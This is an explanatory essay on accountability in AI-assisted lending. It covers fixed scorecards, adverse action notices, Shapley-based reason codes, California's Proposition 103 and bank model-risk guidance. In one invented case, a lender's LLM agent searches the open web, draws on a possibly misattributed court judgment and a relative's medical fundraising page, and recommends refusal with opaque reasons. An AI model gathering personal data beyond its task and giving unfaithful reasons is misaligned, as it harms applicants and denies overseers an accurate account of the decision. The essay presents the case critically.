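# Human-specified inputs and accountability for decisions made by AI

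## Fixed inputs, self-directed search and the meaning of accountability

Banks, insurers and employers have long used statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy or an interview. These models work from inputs, or features, which are items of information about a case, such as income or number of late payments. People usually chose and approved the inputs before the model went into use. A fixed list of approved inputs gives supervisors, courts and applicants something definite to argue about.

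An AI agent is a system that takes several steps toward a goal and chooses some of them itself, including what to look up. When the system rather than its operator decides what to seek and when to stop, the search is self-directed, and nobody can list the inputs before the case arrives. It therefore matters what a fixed list contributes to accountability, and whether records, stated reasons, tests of outcomes, human review or legal liability could contribute the same thing. US consumer credit is the natural place to look because it has the most developed rules on the subject.

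### One applicant, two lenders

Suppose someone applies to two lenders for a $15,000 loan to pay off credit cards. The applicant earns $52,000 a year and took a job at a furniture warehouse a year ago. Both lenders refuse. (The applicant, the lenders and all of their figures are invented.)

Lender A uses a scorecard, a table that converts each of six approved inputs into points. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 150.

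| Approved input | Applicant's entry | Points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $52,000 | 28 | 45 |
| Time with current employer | 1 year | 15 | 35 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 2 | 10 | 55 |
| Share of available credit in use | 71% | 12 | 50 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 9 years | 34 | 40 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | | 124 | 255 |

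*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), from the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes how lenders develop such a table. Its text dates from 2007. The builder starts with a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad. The builder may narrow hundreds of candidate characteristics to a handful, which commonly include past credit performance, current debt, time at the present address and time with the current employer.

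The points come from a fitted model. MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards*, a software maker's documentation, goes through the steps. The builder cuts each characteristic into bands, such as incomes between $40,000 and $60,000, and gives each band a "weight of evidence" that measures how well it separates good borrowers from bad. In its usual form this is the natural logarithm of one share divided by another: the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band, over the share of all bad borrowers who do. A band that holds 20% of the good borrowers and 10% of the bad has a weight of ln 2, about 0.69. A band with 10% of the good and 30% of the bad has a weight of about −1.10. A logistic regression then finds a coefficient b for each characteristic, so that the log-odds of repayment for a given applicant are

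b0 + b1W1 + b2W2 + … + b6W6

where each W is the weight of the band the applicant falls into. The builder scales, shifts and rounds the products, and those are the points.

Because the formula is a plain sum, anyone with the table can work out what would have changed the result. With no late payments, the applicant would have scored 169 and passed. With the highest income in the table and everything else the same, the applicant would have scored 141 and still been refused. The FDIC explains that a bank sets the cutoff by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, so the figure of 150 is a business decision rather than a statistical finding.

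Lender B has no table. Its agent, built on a large language model, reads the application and can then freely search public records and the web. It first searches for the employer's name and finds a local news story about layoffs at the warehouse. It then searches county court records and finds an unpaid $3,100 judgment against a person with the applicant's name. It looks for an address that would tie the judgment to the applicant but finds nothing conclusive. One more search turns up a fundraising page for a relative's medical bills. The agent then stops searching and recommends refusal, citing unstable employment and an unpaid judgment, and lender B accepts the recommendation. The judgment may be against someone else, and it is hard to tell from what the agent wrote whether the fundraising page affected its recommendation.

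This works as a simple loop. At each step the model receives the history so far (the original question and all its earlier reasoning, actions and results) and produces more reasoning and one action. The action is either a call to a tool, such as a search, or a final answer. After a search, the results are added to the history and the step repeats. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 guide to AI in research, finds that agents for literature search are converging on much the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Because every query depends on earlier results, an accident early on, such as a news story happening to rank first, can redirect the rest of the search.

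The agent also decides how long such a search runs, and length is a poor sign of quality. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agents' median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33. The most accurate agent, which answered 74.1% of questions correctly, had the lowest median, and the least accurate, at 38.0%, had the highest. Most searches added no new evidence, and runs that ended in a wrong answer tended to continue well after the agent had stopped finding useful material. Unlike loan applications, these were puzzle questions with known answers, so the figures don't measure error rates in lending. They do suggest that a lender should not treat a large number of searches as proof that an agent reviewed an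 application carefully.

Lender B also allows its agent more freedom than some designers would. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk assessment, holds that an agent in finance should not be an unrestricted decision-maker, and that the surrounding system should control which tools the agent can use, what data it can reach and how its output appears to a human reviewer. An agent that can search the open web is a harder case than one confined to a credit report and a verified payslip, which is much closer to lender A.

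### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition has spread widely since then. It is narrower than the loose everyday use of "accountability", which often means openness or good conduct.

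Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who include them, because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never imposes, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The word "consequences" is deliberately broader than "sanctions" and covers fines, bad publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend a decision. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability, since a lender could publish its whole scorecard without having to answer to anyone.

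Bovens was writing about European public bodies. A private lender owes the public no general account of itself, but statutes require it to give specific accounts to the applicant, to bank supervisors and, if someone sues, to a court. The applicant alone is a weak forum, able to question the lender but rarely to punish it. The supervisor and the court strengthen the applicant's position. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, applies the same definition to applications built on language models, so there is precedent for extending it to AI.

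For decisions about individuals, the definition gives six things to look for in any regime, whether or not that regime relies on a fixed list of inputs.

1. A responsible party. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organization's decision, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. At lender B the hands include the model's developer, the firm that supplied the search tool and the loan staff. One remedy is to hold the organization as a whole to account, without first sorting out which employee did what.

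2. Accurate reasons. An obligation to explain is worth little if the explanation is untrue. For a model, the test is whether the stated reasons describe what actually drove the result.

3. A way to correct errors. Questions need to be able to change something. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a proposal for vetting businesses, gives a concrete version: keep the original record and decision, append the corrected evidence and the reason for the correction, and stop relying on the item that proved wrong.

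4. Exclusion of forbidden grounds. A forum that passes judgment needs a standard to judge by. In lending, the law supplies one by naming protected characteristics, traits such as race or sex on which a decision may not rest.

5. Checking before use. This one fits the definition least comfortably. For Bovens, accountability looks backward, and steering conduct in advance is control, a broader idea. But actors adjust to the judgment they expect, and some parliaments make ministers justify their position before they leave for a meeting in Brussels. A bank that makes a model's builder defend the model to an independent reviewer, who can turn it down, is doing something similar.

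6. Reconstruction afterwards. No forum can question or judge conduct that it cannot establish. Somebody has to be able to show, months later, what the system had in front of it and what it did.

A regime can do well on some of these and badly on others. Lender A's decision is easy to reconstruct but could still be wrong. According to the FDIC manual, some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and a scoring model may then substitute the customer's highest balance to date, which makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit. If that produced the applicant's 71%, and the true figure earned full points, the score would be 162 and the loan would be approved. Every input was on the approved list and the arithmetic was right, so only a way to correct the underlying record would help.

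Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the subject a little differently, into disclosure and justification, oversight, organizational governance, moral and professional responsibility, and enforcement and redress. They also sort the literature into four layers (model provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress) and treat traceability as a property that cuts across them. Their scheme overlaps heavily with the six. They rated only 28 of the 122 studies they reviewed as high quality and found that most of the work was simulated or conceptual. Far more people have proposed mechanisms for holding these systems to account than have measured whether the mechanisms work.

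### Rules that forbid, rules that list, rules that disclose

Credit law mostly does not limit lenders to approved inputs. The reason is clear once we distinguish the different things a rule can do about inputs.

Some rules forbid particular inputs and leave the rest open. The leading example in US lending is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its purpose clause, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. The Act still permits age in some scoring systems. Such a rule would not stop lender B's agent from reading court records or a fundraising page. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, an amendment that took effect on July 21, 2026 narrowed the regulation by removing its "effects test," under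 which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful because of its unequal results.

Other rules allow only the inputs on a list. California's Proposition 103, passed in 1988, takes this approach to car insurance. It names driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience as the main rating factors and lets the insurance commissioner add others. Lender A's scorecard is also limited to a fixed list, but the lender set that limit itself. An agent with open web access can comply with such a rule only if someone restricts its access to the listed items.

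The remaining kind requires a lender to disclose or document the inputs it used but doesn't restrict which inputs it may use. The two best-known instruments in US credit are both of this kind. One is the adverse action notice, which a lender must give to an applicant it turns down or treats less favorably. The notice must state the principal reasons, or main factors, behind the decision. The other is supervisory guidance on model risk management, a bank's practice of documenting, testing, challenging and monitoring the models it relies on.

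The notice rule evidently does not presuppose a fixed list of factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored," and the same standard covers a loan officer who judges a file without a scorecard. Section 615(b) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act may cover more of lender B's methods. As the Federal Reserve sets it out, a lender that refuses consumer credit because of information from a third party other than a credit bureau must tell applicants that they can ask in writing for the reasons within 60 days. An item from a web search would seem to qualify. Like the notice rule, this provision gives applicants a right to learn about the input but does not limit what the lender can use.

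Disclosure rules indirectly narrow the inputs lenders use. A banner on CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post about notices and machine learning, states that the law does not permit lenders to use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. A lender that takes this seriously will avoid inputs it could not name or defend in a letter, and the easy way to comply is to use a short list of familiar ones. Model guidance exerts less pressure. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency with two other bank supervisors, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope, though Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that these tools are still subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general.

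The fixed list of inputs in consumer credit is largely a habit. Scorecards needed one to function, and the legal duties developed when lenders relied on scorecards and human loan officers.

### What greater capability does to a list

A more capable system can use the same inputs in more complex ways, infer more from each input, or choose the inputs itself. People tend to describe all three as "AI is a black box," which hides the different ways they make a fixed list of inputs less useful for accountability.

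Complex use arises if lender A keeps its six inputs but replaces the scorecard with a machine-learning model. Two late payments might then lower the score very little for someone with an old account and low balances, but a great deal for someone who has also just changed jobs. The list of inputs is still accurate, but the points column is gone because the effect of each input now depends on the others. If a score contains late payments multiplied by the share of credit in use, there is no single correct way to divide that product between the two. The CFPB post acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to comply when a decision rests on "complex interrelationships."

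An AI system can infer facts from an input that the input does not state. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) built 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance and an accompanying 143-page rulebook for *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. In one example, a market leases 12,000 square feet and uses the front half to sell groceries, while the rulebook accepts grocery operations only below 5,000 square feet. No field on the form gives the grocery area, so the system has to work out that it is 6,000 square feet and reject the application.

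That inference is harmless, and an underwriter would make the same one. But suppose lender A adds the applicant's own description of the loan's purpose as a seventh approved input, and an applicant writes "Paying off cards after a year of treatment." A language model can infer from this one input that the applicant was seriously ill, perhaps lost income, and may fall ill again. The reviewer who approved "purpose of loan" did not separately approve any of those facts, and the list of inputs would be the same whether or not the model used them.

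When the system chooses its own inputs, people cannot even name them in advance. Richardson and colleagues also tested a limited form of this. In another of their examples, the application omits the size of the grocery area, so the agent searches outside data. It finds that the business leases 8,000 square feet and that groceries take up a third of it, which gives about 2,667 square feet, under the limit. Their agentic system did better overall than two simpler designs, with the largest gains where facts were missing or the reasoning took several steps. The applications were synthetic, a language model wrote the rulebook, and the outside data were simulated, so a working insurer may not see gains of the same size. Some gain is still plausible, because a system that can look up a missing fact will often decide better than one that has to guess, and lenders will want that advantage.

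In that experiment, the researchers chose what the outside data contained, and a reviewer could have read all of it beforehand. Lender B's agent searches the web, so it could use different information to decide two otherwise identical applications. For example, one applicant might have a common name, or a local paper might have covered only one applicant's employer. A reviewer could get a list of what the agent used in each case only after the search is over.

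## How adverse action notices draw reasons from a fixed set of inputs

Lender A knows before anyone applies which six inputs could count against an applicant. When it refuses someone, it must state in an adverse action notice which of them mattered most, and that notice is often the only account of the decision the applicant sees. How useful the notice is depends on both the list of inputs and how the model uses them.

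### The duty and what it leaves out

Congress added the notice duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B implements it. A lender must answer within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses credit, it must either give the applicant a statement of reasons or explain how to get one. The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low. Lender A therefore cannot simply write that the applicant scored 124 and needed 150.

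The official CFPB commentary generally requires that reasons "accurately describe" the factors used. A lender that uses a scoring system may also cite only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) cites a 1976 Senate report and later court rulings on the purposes of the duty to give reasons. Having to explain each refusal discourages lenders from refusing on forbidden grounds. Applicants who learn the reasons can try to address them, and can correct any wrong information the lender used. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that deterrence works only if the stated reasons are true, because a lender could otherwise refuse someone for a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason.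 They also note that the deterrent is aimed mainly at deliberate discrimination.

Despite these purposes, a lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. For example, the commentary allows a notice to list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The rule does not set a number of reasons, but the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

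The duty is therefore to name the right inputs, and lenders have built their systems to do that. A lender typically assigns each input a reason code in advance, and each code stands for a short phrase, such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations." When the lender refuses someone, its software picks the codes and prints the phrases. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* offers sample forms with a checklist of principal reasons. With six inputs, lender A needs about six phrases, and a lawyer can check each of them once.

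Every additional input needs a phrase that is true, specific and fit to send to a customer. Under Appendix C, a lender that ticks the nearest item on the sample form has not complied if the real factor was something else. A lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references," not "insufficient credit references." In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB reasoned that if an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a credit line because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit, a card company, had limited customers' credit lines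 partly because they used merchants such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Few lenders would want to cite certain inputs in an adverse action notice, and some inputs have no accurate short name. For example, a modeler can combine dozens of fields into a few statistical composites that predict default well, but no phrase on a list of reasons would describe any of them accurately. This encourages lenders to use short lists of familiar inputs.

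The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the 2022 circular, the bureau had said that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defense. The banner on the archived CFPB post, which rules out such algorithms, refers readers to this circular.

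The duty remained after the circulars were withdrawn. Both were based on the text of the statute and the regulation, and the 2023 circular described circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's page for Regulation B, describes the April 2026 rule that removed the effects test and still lists adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. Shanklin and colleagues likewise find that the 2026 rule left the notice requirements in place. A lender that cited complexity as a defense in court today would face the same legal text as in 2022, but no longer a federal agency's published reading of it. The lender would have somewhat more room to argue about how specific a phrase like "purchasing history" needs to be.

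### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for picking the principal reasons in a scoring system, but requires neither. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and cites the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

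Here are both methods applied to lender A's refusal. The averages, like the lender, are invented.

| Approved input | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 28 | 30 | 2 | 33 | 5 |
| Time with current employer | 15 | 25 | 10 | 26 | 11 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 10 | 37 | 27 | 41 | 31 |
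| Share of available credit in use | 12 | 17 | 5 | 33 | 21 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 34 | 23 | −11 | 24 | −10 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 25 | 22 | −3 | 22 | −3 |
| Total | 124 | 154 | 30 | 179 | 55 |

Late payments rank first under either comparison, but the second reason depends on which one the lender uses. People who barely pass also tend to use their credit cards heavily, so the applicant's 71% is ordinary among them and a short time in the job stands out more. Compared with applicants in general, heavy card use is the bigger problem. If lender A gives two reasons, it can cite late payments and either time with employer or share of credit in use, and both notices would follow a method that the commentary endorses.

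The difference could decide whether this applicant gets the loan. If the 71% comes from the unreported credit limit described earlier, correcting the record would reverse the refusal. But an applicant who is told that the problems were late payments and a new job has no reason to check the credit limit. Even a full 35 points for time with employer would raise the score only to 144, which is still too low for approval. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem, because both methods rank the same four inputs highest.

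Even so, a scorecard keeps this disagreement small and easy to see. The points are added together, so the shortfall on one input does not depend on the applicant's other entries, and the six shortfalls sum exactly to the gap in total score between the applicant and the comparison group. Anyone with the table and the two sets of averages can see why the notices differ.

### Dividing up a complex score

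The two methods date from 1982. In its post on machine learning, the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might not know how to apply them to newer models. Both methods need a points column, which lender A would no longer have if it replaced its scorecard with a neural network that uses the same six inputs.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from Wells Fargo, a large US bank, for calculating how much each input contributed to an adverse credit decision. The method uses a model that estimates the log-odds of default, so a higher number is worse. It compares the applicant with a reference profile, a set of input values that the lender would approve. It then divides the difference in log-odds between the two among the inputs, and the inputs with the largest shares become the reasons. The company later filed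 a patent application on the procedure.

If the model is a plain sum, each input's share is its term for the applicant minus its term for the reference. Dividing the difference is harder when inputs interact, as in the earlier example of late payments multiplied by the share of credit in use. The applicant has 2 late payments and uses 0.71 of the available credit, and the reference has 0 and uses 0.30. The product is 1.42 for the applicant and 0 for the reference, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1.42.

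The method changes the reference's inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. If late payments change first, the product rises from 0 to 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, and the change in credit use then adds the other 0.82. If credit use changes first, the product stays at 0, and late payments then add the whole 1.42. The amount attributed to each input depends on the order, and there is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages over both. The average is (0.60 + 1.42)/2 = 1.01 for late payments and (0.82 + 0)/2 = 0.41 for credit use, which add up to 1.42.

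The same averaging works for any number of inputs and any model. It is a version of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Because it uses one fixed profile as the starting point, its name is Baseline Shapley. For input k,

share of k = Σ [s! (K − s − 1)! / K!] × [f(S and k) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. K is the total number of inputs, and s is the number in S. f(S) is the model's log-odds when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S change before k does. The calculation needs 2^K runs of the model, which is 64 for lender A. Nair and colleagues consider it practical up to about 20 inputs, or roughly a million runs.

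In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the bureau had warned that after-the-fact explanation tools only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. Some popular tools approximate the model by fitting a simpler one to inputs close to a single applicant's. Baseline Shapley does not need this approximation, because every number in its formula comes from running the lender's actual model, and the shares add up exactly to the difference they explain.

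However, the formula runs the model on some profiles that may be impossible. Partway through a reordering, a profile might combine the applicant's card balance and percentage of credit in use with the reference's credit limit, even though the three numbers are inconsistent. Models are unreliable on such profiles. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend treating closely related inputs as one, and their case study shows that this also improves the notices. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs, trained a neural network, and refused anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeded 25%. For one refused applicant, with an 86% chance of default, three of the four largest shares went to different measures of overdue debt, so a notice with four reasons would have listed overdue debt three times. After the researchers merged the related inputs, overdue debt accounted for 76%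 of the difference and a short credit history for 30%, with small favorable items offsetting the excess over 100%.

Merging inputs can make the letter harder to write. If lender A's model used the card balance, the credit limit and the percentage in use as one group, the lender could not tell from a large share for the group which of the three to name. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) make this point about their own version of the method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. It is a practical concern when a rule requires specific reasons.

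### Choosing whom to compare with

The Shapley formula does not determine the reference profile. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use the best or nearly the best value of every input, and they suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the approvable profile closest to the applicant's, which would show the smallest changes that would have led to approval. That profile is harder to explain to customers because it varies by applicant, and it depends on a boundary that the lender has only estimated from data. A lender could also search for the closest approvable profile while changing only inputs the applicant can influence.

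In their case study, the researchers used the 75th percentile of each input as the reference, which had a 1.6% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance, just over the 25% limit. The applicant and the reference differed by 3.24 in log-odds, and the method attributed about 60% of that difference to a short credit history and 31% to credit inquiries in the past year. But a drop of only 0.22 would have brought the applicant to the limit. The notice would therefore mostly explain why the applicant was not an excellent borrower, rather than why the lender refused a borderline one.

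Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the standard for approval. A notice is meant to explain why the lender refused instead of approving, the commentary's example uses applicants at or just above the passing score, and people who want to qualify need to know where they fell short. This is a good argument, and the Wells Fargo method allows for it. But it still leaves many possible references, because many different people score just above the cutoff.

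In October 2026, Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov tested how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit records with six groups of inputs, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five runs of the simulation, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They drew the 50 at random in one version and picked the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant in the other. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

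The researchers had written the true formula for default themselves, so they could also test what happened when they replaced the trained model with it. The leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group changed the reasons far more than errors in the model did.

For one applicant, the leading reason depended on the comparison group. This person had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $30,800. The random comparison group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half of its members had any late payments. In that comparison, late payments accounted for more than the entire gap, and card use made a slightly negative contribution. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit, so card use became the leading reason by a wide margin. The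 researchers chose this case because it was extreme, but the applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons, and both groups consisted of people who had just qualified.

In the same case, the applicant's oldest account was 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with the random group. The researchers had built their simulated data so that a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit, and they caution that this pattern is not evidence about real borrowers. But a model can learn similarly unexpected patterns from real data. A lender that followed the commentary could then give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too long or too short. The reason would be accurate, but almost any applicant would wrongly take it to mean too short.

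Lenders can prevent this problem by how they design the model. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should be monotone wherever common sense calls for it, meaning that more late payments can never lower the estimated risk and a longer credit history can never raise it. In a simulation, they trained one network with these constraints and one without. On new data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the unconstrained one, so the constraints did not make the rankings less accurate.

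### When the largest share is not the best thing to fix

After choosing a reference, a lender must still decide how to treat the joint effects of inputs. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

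| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

In half of all orderings, credit history changes before credit use and adds nothing, and in the other half it changes afterwards and adds 4. Credit history therefore averages 2, as does credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet lowering credit use alone would remove the full 4, more than fixing either factor in the notice. If the applicant had missed the cutoff by 3.5, lower credit use would have been enough for approval, while fixing delinquency alone or inquiries alone would not. And if the credit use figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

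The last column is an unreliable basis for ranking factors. It adds up to 13.5, although the whole difference is only 9.5, because it counts the joint effect twice. It also fails in the opposite case, which Shanklin and colleagues describe too. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant is bad on both. Changing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for each, and a notice based on it could omit the largest problem in the file. Baseline Shapley would give each factor 2.

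The commentary requires the principal reasons but does not define "principal" for a model with joint effects, so it does not settle which of these rankings a lender should use. Because a notice need not state how much each factor counted, the applicant cannot tell which ranking the lender used. Dividing up the joint effect is defensible if the notice is mainly meant to show what the decision rested on, but the lender would do better to list the changes that would help most if the main purpose is to help someone fix a record or catch a mistake.

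Computer scientists have encountered a more general form of this difficulty. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what drove a system's output, and they have proposed many measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how far the score falls when the factors named in an explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those factors are kept. Both sound like reasonable tests of a notice.

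Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank notices differently in the four-factor example. Suppose one notice names credit use and delinquency, and another names delinquency and inquiries. Removing the factors in the first notice lowers the log-odds by 7, while removing those in the second lowers them by only 5.5, so the first scores higher on comprehensiveness. But keeping only credit use and delinquency preserves just 3 of the original 9.5, because credit use has no effect without a short history. Keeping only delinquency and inquiries preserves 5.5, so the second notice scores better on sufficiency.

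The problem extends beyond this example. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They attribute this to "faithful" being an incomplete instruction. A list of factors can mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it, and a test can check only one claim at a time. The legal phrase "accurately describe" is incomplete in the same way. To judge whether lender A's notices are accurate, an examiner would first have to specify what claim a notice makes about the model.

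Tests of commercial explanation tools face this problem too. In 2023, the research organization FinRegLab and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested tools that explain credit models. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the testers used different criteria for judging the reasons. A good result on one criterion would not show how one of these tools, or a newer one, does on the others.

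### How much of the accuracy comes from the list

A fixed list of inputs allows three checks that work however complex the model is and don't require agreement about Shapley values. An examiner can detect one serious kind of false reason, a factor outside lender A's six inputs, without inspecting the model. The applicant can ask what value the lender had for each input and check whether it is correct. The lender can rerun the model with a corrected value to see whether the decision changes.

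The inputs cannot be ranked from the list alone. A scorecard's points column largely determined their order, but with a complex model the order depends on the reference profile and on the treatment of joint effects. Neither the profile nor that treatment appears on the list or in the notice.

A poor ranking can do more damage when the model has more inputs. In both the scorecard refusal and the four-factor example, the lender could fix the important omission by giving four reasons instead of two. A notice with four reasons leaves out only two inputs if the model has six, so the lender can give useful reasons even if its method for ranking them is debatable. If the model has 300 inputs, the notice leaves out almost all of them, and what the applicant learns depends heavily on the ranking method. Merging related inputs helps, but it makes the reasons less specific.

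A lender could also abuse the remaining freedom by waiting until it has seen the results and then choosing the comparison group that produces the letter it likes best. The applicant would have a hard time contesting that letter, since every candidate letter would be accurate by some reasonable standard. Lenders can guard against this as they already do with inputs, by settling the reference profile, the grouping of inputs and the rule for joint effects before they refuse anyone, writing those choices down, and letting a supervisor see them.

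## Approving inputs before a model is used

Writing down a lender's choices in advance is most useful when someone can reject them. A public official has that power over car insurers' choices in California, while another employee of the bank usually has it over the choices in a bank's credit model.

### A list with legal force

California's Proposition 103, which added section 1861.02 to the state's Insurance Code, requires insurers to weight three mandatory rating factors in a set order: the driver's safety record, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner can add other factors by regulation, but only if they have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Using any criterion without approval is unfair discrimination under the statute, even if it predicts claims well.

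To add or remove a factor, the commissioner must publish a proposal with reasons, take public comments and respond to them. Opponents can then challenge the regulation in court. The optional factors have included vehicle type, a student's grades, marital status and the rate of claims where the driver keeps the car. The commissioner removed gender in 2019. Credit history is not on the list, although insurers in most other states use it.

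An identifiable person is therefore accountable for each optional factor. Proposition 103 also made the commissioner an elected official, so voters can remove one whose choices they dislike. Insurers are separately accountable for how they use the factors, because they need the commissioner's approval to change their rates and members of the public can intervene in the approval proceedings.

Setting an order of importance for the inputs helps settle which ones matter most, in a way that a list alone can't. Lender A's inputs were fixed, but reasonable methods still gave different answers about which had mattered most. Proposition 103 settles part of that question by law, though people argued for years about what the law meant. The regulations at first compared the mandatory factors with the average weight of the optional ones. In an invented example, years of experience move premiums by 10%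 on average, the driver's area moves them by 25%, and four other optional factors move them by 5% each. The optional factors average 9% and pass the test, even though area counts for far more than experience. A state appeals court accepted the averaging method in 2000. Regulations adopted in 2006 closed this gap by comparing each optional factor separately.

Evidence on how well the list has worked is mixed and mostly indirect. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reported in 2013 that Californians' average spending on car insurance was slightly lower in 2010 than in 1989, while the national average rose by more than 40%. But Proposition 103 also ordered a cut in rates and introduced advance approval of rate changes, so the comparison cannot isolate the list's effect.

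Insurers worked around the list of approved factors. Occupation is not on it, but they offered discounts to members of certain groups, many of which they defined by job or education. Information about people's jobs therefore affected prices without being approved as a factor. In 2019 the state's Department of Insurance reported that drivers in poorer areas were less likely to get these discounts.

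The list can also keep out useful information. California first let insurers use tracking devices in 2009, but only to measure mileage. The devices can also record speeding and hard braking, which plausibly predict crashes and which drivers can control. An insurer that wants to use this data must first persuade the commissioner, and approval of a better predictor may take years or never come.

### How a bank reviews a model

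No official approves lender A's six inputs. If lender A is a bank, the closest equivalent to such approval is model risk management. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC set out what they regard as good practice in the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which they issued jointly on April 17, 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and kept the same basic steps.

Development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, because the purpose guides the choice of data, method and tests. Lender A might write that its scorecard estimates the chance that an applicant for an unsecured personal loan will fall 90 days behind within two years. If the marketing department later wants to use the score to set credit card limits, the statement makes it clear that this is a new use that needs new analysis.

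Developers then select the data and test its quality and relevance. Lender A has six inputs, so it can check them one at a time. To check the share of available credit in use, an analyst could count the credit files that lack a reported limit. That count would reveal the problem that may have produced the applicant's 71%, before anyone was refused a loan because of it.

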